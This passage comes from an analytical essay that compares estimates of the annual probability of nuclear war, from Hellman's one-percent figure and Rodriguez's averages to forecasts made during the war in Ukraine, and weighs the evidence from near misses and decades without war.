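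Rodriguez averaged estimates from history, expert surveys and forecasters. Besides GCRI's study and the 2008 conference survey, she used a 2005 survey by US Senator Richard Lugar and a 2015 survey of 50 national security experts by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century. She also used unpublished forecasts from Good Judgment Inc., a company that employs "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

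| Source | Any nuclear war, per year | US–Russia war, per year |
|---|---|---|
| One war with nuclear use in 74 years | 1.4% | |
| 2008 conference survey | 0.39% | |
| Lugar survey | 2.09% | |
| GCRI median | | 0.9% |
| 2015 expert survey | | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 0.40% | 0.01% |
| Simple average | 1.1% | 0.38% |

The figures in each column reproduce her published average, as well as the averages of 1.17% and 0.39% she gave before correcting a mistake in the superforecasters' estimate. This is good evidence that the 1.1% includes nothing from GCRI, and therefore nothing from Hellman.

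The resemblance between 1.1% and Hellman's one percent is a coincidence. Hellman estimated the rate of full-scale war between two countries, while Rodriguez's figure covers any nuclear attack by any state. Her inputs are also weak. The one nuclear war she counts in 74 years is the Second World War, when, as she acknowledges, no other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The experts in the Lugar survey gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none occurred in that time.

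Hellman influenced Rodriguez's 0.38% estimate through GCRI's median of 0.9%. GCRI's figure covers only inadvertent war, but Rodriguez used it for all war between the United States and Russia because she expected most of the risk to come from accidents. She averaged it with two other figures, and it makes up 78% of the sum of the three. Without it, the average would be about 0.13%.

Hellman's work accounts for much less of the result, because GCRI took only its crisis rate from him. Halving that rate lowers GCRI's mean by about a quarter. If it lowered the median by the same proportion, Rodriguez's average would drop from 0.38% to 0.31%.

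The choice of average makes more difference. Readers of the analysis suggested a geometric mean, which suits numbers that differ by powers of ten. The cube root of 0.9 × 0.24 × 0.01 is 0.13, so this method also gives 0.13% a year. One reader argued that such averages have performed better in practice. But if the three figures are equally credible values for the true rate, the chance of war next year is their simple average.

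A geometric mean also gives the lowest estimate a strong influence. Without the superforecasters' 0.01%, the geometric mean would be 0.46%. Their estimate covered only a nuclear attack that killed someone in Russia before 2021. Using GCRI's mean of 2% instead of its median would raise the simple average to 0.75%. Rodriguez warned that her figures were "deceptively precise" and would have preferred a formal Bayesian method but did not have time for one.

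### Forecasts during the war in Ukraine

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) tried to work out whether people should leave London. Eight forecasters, some from outside the group, estimated a 0.067% chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia in the next month, or about 0.8% a year. They did not mention Hellman, but they thought Rodriguez's 0.38% was too high for the period since the Cold War because governments had found new ways to de-escalate and had learned from close calls. Their figure was higher because of the invasion. One forecaster started from about 0.1% a year and raised it tenfold.

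Another forecaster, Nuño Sempere, reached a similar result from the historical record. He used the 1/(*n* + 2) rule that GCRI had applied to launch decisions, with *n* as the number of years without a war. He counted from 1953, which he took as the start of Russia's nuclear arsenal, and got 1/71, or 1.4% a year. He halved this because he thought the rule tended to overestimate.

J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist at the think tank New America, objected to what looked to him like a downward adjustment from Rodriguez's figure. The forecasters had linked to a "new" method of de-escalation, but it was the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963, and several arms control treaties had collapsed. Scoblic would have adjusted upwards, to an annual 0.65% for the period before the invasion.

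Two of the forecasters replied that Rodriguez should have used a geometric mean, which gives a starting point of 0.13%. Scoblic accepted that this would lower his own figure somewhat, and said he had not looked closely at how she reached hers. He was right about the hotline and the treaties, but the 0.38% was a poor starting point for either side because it depended heavily on GCRI's median.

Scoblic's estimate for the first year of the war used a short chain like Hellman's. He gave a 5% chance of conventional war between NATO and Russia and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear, which makes 1.25% a year. That is not far from Samotsvety's 0.8%. They disagreed more about what would happen next:

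| | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia | 0.8% a year | 1.25% a year |
| London is hit, given an exchange | 18% | 65% |
| London is hit | 0.14% a year | 0.8% a year |

The second row most closely matches Hellman's 10% to 50% for the step from first use to full-scale war. The forecasters thought leaders would have chances to de-escalate at each stage and strong reasons to avoid strikes on each other's capitals. Scoblic answered that each side would also have a strong incentive to fire before it lost its weapons. He cited an American general, John Hyten, who said in 2018 that his command's annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war. An exercise is weak evidence of what leaders would do, but there has been no nuclear exchange to compare it with.

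In October 2022, Samotsvety (2022) gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. If it did, they put the chance of nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine at 9.6%, and if it spread, the chance of London being hit at 23%. Together, these estimates give a 1.6% chance of a wider nuclear conflict and a 0.36% chance of a strike on London. Individual forecasts ranged from 0.5% to 42% for nuclear use and from 0.001% to 40% for its spread. Samotsvety compared its results with Rodriguez's averages and several other forecasts, but not with Hellman's.

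Hellman's wartime estimate of about 17% a year was for a major nuclear war, while Samotsvety's 16% was for Russia using any nuclear weapon in Ukraine, so the similar figures don't show agreement. If a strike on London is a rough sign of full-scale war, Hellman's estimate of that risk was nearly 50 times Samotsvety's. Both estimates made it most likely that no one would use a nuclear weapon in the following year, so the fact that no one did is only weak evidence of which was closer.

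## Where the estimates part and what the evidence shows

Nobody can measure the true rate of full-scale nuclear war. The choice between Hellman's estimate of one percent a year and much lower estimates such as Ord's therefore depends on how dangerous one thinks past near misses were, and how strongly one takes decades without a nuclear war as evidence that the risk is low. Critics also question whether a single rate can describe a risk that changes with politics, and whether anyone should put a number on a kind of war that has never happened.

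### Near misses

Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. He dates the era from 1955, so by 2021 the coin had landed on tails 66 times. If it had fallen straight onto tails every time, it would probably be heavily weighted towards tails. But he argues that it teetered on its edge in 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that smaller wobbles in other years are also evidence of danger.

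Hellman sometimes estimates the chance that someone who held back would have gone ahead from how the people involved disagreed. In Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an order from a more senior American general because he feared it would lead to combat with Russian troops at Pristina airport. One of the two generals thought the risk worth taking, so Hellman suggests a rough 50% chance that the British general would have thought so too. Two people are far too few to support such a figure, and Hellman adds that an analyst would still have to estimate how likely obeying the order was to lead to fighting.

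Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, studied 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 for the British institute Chatham House. These include false alarms caused by an exercise tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980, and two crises between India and Pakistan. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, because individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol, and they ask how long this luck can last.

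Tertrais (2017), in *“On the Brink”—Really?*, reviewed dozens of alleged crises and technical incidents and placed them between "not-so-close" and "very distant". He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible and careful. Both sides therefore agree that human judgement kept these incidents from getting worse, but they disagree about whether it is reliable. The incidents are evidence of a working safeguard if most trained officers would have shown the same restraint, and of luck if the outcome depended on who was on duty.

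The case of the Soviet submarine B-59, whose captain reportedly ordered a nuclear torpedo armed in 1962, shows how hard it is to estimate the chance that a near miss would have led to nuclear use. Hellman thinks 25% would not be unreasonable, since one of the two officers involved wanted to fire. Lewis and Aghlani (2016) write in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* that the four submarines on the mission had authority to launch without central command. But Scouras writes in *Framing the Questions* that three senior officers on board had to consent, and that one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded the captain to surface. If each officer independently had a 50% chance of agreeing, the chance of use would be Hellman's 25% with two officers and 12.5% with three.

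Officers under attack in the same submarine were unlikely to decide independently, and the captain may never have wanted to fire. Baum and colleagues cite a later account in which Arkhipov only helped calm the captain down. If that account is right, the chance of a deliberate launch was close to zero.

Scouras concludes that the submarine and the other incidents of 1962 could support either Kennedy's high odds of war or Bundy's low ones. He also notes that Bundy could have allowed for surprises like the torpedo in his estimate, which weakens Hellman's reason for discounting it.

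Other incidents are no easier to rate. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019) describes an American bomber carrying at least three thermonuclear weapons that took a wrong course over Alaska in August 1962. It flew about 1,300 miles and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace before a ground radar station noticed the error and turned it back. That October, during the Cuban crisis, an air base in California test-launched a missile without Washington's knowledge, while crews were preparing the missiles around it for nuclear use. A safeguard did stop the bomber, though late, but none stopped the missile launch, and nobody knows whether the Soviet Union noticed it.

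The annual risk depends heavily on these ratings. If each of the 13 incidents in the Chatham House study had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, together they would account for a risk of about 0.2% a year over 66 years. At 10% each, the figure would be about 2%. The absence of war favours the lower rating, but not decisively, since the chance of all 13 incidents passing without war is 88% at 1% each and 25% at 10% each. Neither annual figure is an estimate of the risk of full-scale war that Hellman considered, because some of the incidents did not involve the United States or Russia, and the study has no Chinese or North Korean cases.

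Soviet records of what commanders saw and ordered would narrow the range of estimates for 1962. For the other incidents, several historians could rate the same files independently. That would at least separate disagreements about the facts from disagreements about what counts as a close call.

### Decades without a nuclear war

The years without a nuclear war are strong evidence against an annual rate of ten percent, but distinguishing one percent from a tenth of a percent would require centuries more without a war.

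| Annual probability | Chance of 66 years without war | Years without war needed to reject it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 52% | about 300 |
| 3% | 13% | about 100 |
| 10% | 0.1% | about 30 |

Someone who initially thought annual risks of 0.1% and 1% were equally likely should still assign a probability of about 35% to the 1% figure after 66 years without a nuclear war. It would take about 330 such years to bring the odds against the 1% figure to 20 to 1.

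Barrett and colleagues used the record to check their 2013 model. If an event has not happened in *n* independent years, the highest annual probability consistent with that record at the 95% level is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). They counted the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, the period in which they assumed the warning systems in their model were in place, and got a limit of 8%. Their mean estimates of 1% and 2% were well below that limit, but an estimate of 7% would also have passed, and they acknowledged that many readers would find even 8% too high for the test to be useful. Counting 66 years lowers the limit to 4.4%, which is still above Hellman's entire range.

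In *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, Steward (2017), a mathematician and Air National Guard officer, finds the record consistent with an average of one war between nuclear rivals every hundred years. He opens the paper with the captain of the *Titanic*, who said in 1907 that he had never been in an accident worth speaking about.

Steward also examines studies that try to learn more from the record by comparing pairs of countries. One concluded that pairs without nuclear weapons were between 893,000 and 8.5 million times as likely to go to war as pairs in which both sides had them. He finds this unconvincing because the data included many pairs with no obvious reason to fight and the method fails when one outcome never occurs. A later study handled that problem better, but its results were too uncertain to show how much nuclear weapons deter war.

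Rodriguez estimated the rate by counting the Second World War as one nuclear war. Baum and colleagues give four reasons against this. The war began before nuclear weapons existed and, as Rodriguez acknowledged, no other country could retaliate with them. The risk in any year also depends on that year's politics. Several near misses could have turned out differently, which suggests a higher rate. Finally, only people who are alive can count the years without a war.

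Philosophers call this last problem an observer selection effect. If every nuclear war killed everyone, anyone looking back would see a history without one, whether the annual risk was 0.1% or 10%. The absence of past nuclear wars would then be no evidence about the size of that risk.

But the effect is small if most nuclear wars leave survivors. Suppose 2% of full-scale wars leave nobody alive, borrowing Ord's figure for the chance that such a war causes an existential catastrophe of any kind. If the chance of a full-scale war is 1% a year, the chance that people looking back find 66 years without one rises only from 51.5% to 52%. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, sees no credible scenario in which humans fail to survive, and on that view the effect disappears.

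This chance is larger if histories with fewer people are given less weight, though that weighting is contested. If each war would have halved the number of people able to look back, the chance rises to 68%. The record is then even weaker evidence for distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.1% rate, but it still favours the lower rate.

The record also does not show why there has been no nuclear war. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* compares the question with the causes of the First World War, on which scholars still disagree after studying millions of pages of documents. If deterrence kept the peace, the past may be a fair guide to future risk for as long as deterrence lasts, but it is a worse guide if the peace depended on luck or other political conditions.

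### One rate for changing politics

Hellman defends a constant rate on the grounds that nobody can foresee the dangerous periods, and this defence is stronger than it may seem. Suppose that each year has a 2% chance of bringing a great crisis, that a year with such a crisis has a 30% chance of war, and that any other year has a 0.4% chance. If nobody knows in advance which kind of year is coming, the chance of war that year is 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.004, or about 1%. If crises also arrive independently of one another, the formula for a constant rate gives the right answer over any number of years, even though each year's risk turns out to be either 30% or 0.4%.

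The defence is weaker when people know something about the year ahead. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with baseball. The Cleveland Indians had won the World Series twice in 114 years, or 1.8% of the time, but oddsmakers gave them a 17% chance in 2018 because they had a good team. Baum and colleagues apply the same reasoning to nuclear war. They think of a state as having an inclination to use nuclear weapons and a threshold that the inclination must cross. A war or severe crisis raises the inclination, while a more hawkish leader or a new low-yield weapon may lower the threshold. Analysts can observe some of these changes, and they lose useful information if they leave them out of a forecast.

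Hellman accepted this when he raised his estimate during the war in Ukraine. The disagreement is about how far into the future current conditions remain a useful guide.

The evidence on sudden crises favours Hellman. Since 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used its Doomsday Clock to show how close it thinks the world is to nuclear war. Scouras points out that the Cuban crisis came while the clock indicated falling risk, and that the 1991 coup attempt against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came when it indicated its lowest risk. The clock has no defined scale and is set by an obscure procedure, so careful forecasters might do better. Hostility that lasts for years, as in the Cold War or since the invasion of Ukraine, is easier to take into account.

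A constant rate also implies that nuclear war is almost certain eventually, however low the rate, but this isn't true if the rate falls fast enough. Baum and colleagues mention a 1989 model by Rudolf Avenhaus and others in which the probability declines every year. If it started at 1% and lost a twentieth of its value each year, the chance of nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18%. But the war in Ukraine and the collapse of arms control treaties are reasons to doubt that the risk is steadily falling.

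Uncertainty about the annual rate also affects the estimated chance of war over a century. If the true rate is constant but equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the chance of war next year is 1%. The chance over a century is 47%, compared with 63% for a rate known to be 1%, because a century at the lower rate would probably pass without a war. Spreading belief evenly on a logarithmic scale across Hellman's range of 0.3% to 3% has a smaller effect, giving a 61% chance over a century.

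Serious confrontations between nuclear states are common enough for researchers to score forecasts of them. If forecasters could regularly predict the timing of these confrontations a year or more ahead, Hellman's main reason for using a constant rate would be much weaker.

### Whether to give a number

Hellman argues that even a very rough estimate can settle whether relying on nuclear deterrence indefinitely is an acceptable risk. James Schlesinger, a former American defence secretary, thought the United States would depend on deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", while McNamara thought that doing so would destroy nations. Hellman would accept a one in 100 million chance each year that deterrence fails, which is comparable to the chance of an extinction-causing asteroid impact, but he would not accept a 1% chance. These rates differ by a factor of a million, so a 1% estimate could be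 ten times too high and still count against Schlesinger's position. Even at a tenth of that rate, 0.1% a year, a child born today would have an 8% chance of seeing a nuclear war within 85 years.

This is a good argument for trying to estimate the order of magnitude, but it does not show that anyone has got it right. Scouras, who suggested the argument to Hellman, considers the validity of all existing estimates questionable. In the Lugar survey, the 79 answers on the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years ranged from 0% to 100%. Only 18 fell in the most common bracket, 1% to 9%.

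Scouras also noticed that individual judgements about nuclear war and nuclear terrorism tend to fall at either 1% or 50%, which suggests that human intuition on such questions is coarse. This casts some doubt on the informal polls that Hellman cites in support of one percent. Scouras views Hellman's 2008 estimate more favourably because it is one of the few based on a specific analysis, and he commends its use of a range. He quotes Hellman's range of 0.2% to 1% for a crisis that leads to nuclear use, although the text of his 2019 article gives the upper limit as one in 1,000 instead of one in 100.

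Analysis has not produced agreement among the experts either. For nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn's model gave a 29% chance within a decade, while the political scientist John Mueller calculated a chance of less than one in a million per attempt. Scouras thinks researchers should either show that the problem is intractable or use better methods, including surveys that record each expert's assumptions and uncertainty. The estimates differ so widely that many must be badly wrong, but we can't tell which ones from the disagreement alone.

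Toton and Scouras have a more specific objection to accident chains and fault trees. They regard nuclear deterrence as a complex system, in which a small cause can have a disproportionate effect and the behavior of the whole can't always be predicted from its parts. Such a system could fail even if every part worked, just as a pilot can lose an aircraft through a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable. A fault tree made up of separate failures would miss this. Toton and Scouras do not estimate how often such failures happen, so their objection shows that a fault tree may be incomplete, but not that its total is far too low. The objection also has less force against Hellman's later argument, which starts from whole crises instead of dividing the system into parts.

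Toton and Scouras suggest starting with simple models. They give the example of slime moulds, whose single cells sometimes gather and crawl like one organism. Biologists had looked without success for special cells that direct the movement, until Evelyn Keller and Lee Segel explained it with a model of two quantities, the density of the cells and the concentration of a chemical they follow. Toton and Scouras would test a model of deterrence by using it to calculate the risk from the known close calls of 1962. But nobody knows the true risk in 1962, so the test could show only whether the model agrees with somebody's judgement.

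They also cite JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government. It concluded in 2009 that nobody can validate a predictive model of a rare event that has never occurred, and that people should not rely on unvalidated models. JASON recommended working on smaller parts of the problem that researchers can test.

Analysts at Brookings advise experts not to give numerical probabilities. They recall the economist Alain Enthoven telling an Air Force general, "I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." They accept that Bayesian methods can help people revise their own beliefs, but see no way to decide between Kennedy's odds and Bundy's. They think teams of forecasters face the same problem, because forecasters need a good estimate of how often such events happen.

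They also expect estimates to be too high during a confrontation. Outsiders hear leaders' public threats but do not see private efforts to reduce the danger, so each repeated threat pushes the estimates up. This is a stronger objection to Hellman's 17% for the war in Ukraine than to his long-run figure. The analysts would identify how a leader might come to use nuclear weapons, and would reduce what he could gain by it, instead of estimating probabilities.

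Even this approach requires some view of which dangers are more likely. Baum and colleagues give the example of missiles kept ready for immediate launch. High alert may deter a deliberate attack, but it also makes an accidental launch more likely, so experts cannot choose the best alert level without comparing the probabilities of the two. That comparison is harder to check if they make it only in words.

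*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), by a National Academies committee whose work Hellman had tried to influence in 2020, takes a middle position. It says that analysts with little data can calculate a scenario's probability from a series of conditional probabilities, as Hellman did in his accident chain. But it also says they should examine how the steps depend on one another, allow for changes over time and open their assumptions to outside review. Hellman explained his assumptions clearly, but he kept the rate constant and combined the extremes of his ranges without asking whether the steps were related.

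The committee found few efforts within the American government to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. One exception is a qualitative tool at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. Its analysts update their assessment of each nuclear-armed adversary daily, and the president received at least two briefings on the results early in the crisis over Ukraine. The tool leaves out accidental and inadvertent launches, the subject of GCRI's 2013 model, as well as minor conflicts, so its assessments could not confirm or correct an estimate of the total risk even if the command published them.

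Hellman has suggested avoiding part of the criticism by estimating only how often major crises occur. Because at least one such crisis has happened, nobody could object that the analysis concerns an unprecedented event. Researchers could also ask experts to forecast lesser crises and false alarms, then check the forecasts. Accurate forecasts would justify more trust in estimates for the early steps of an accident chain, but the probability that a crisis leads to nuclear war would still be a matter of judgement.
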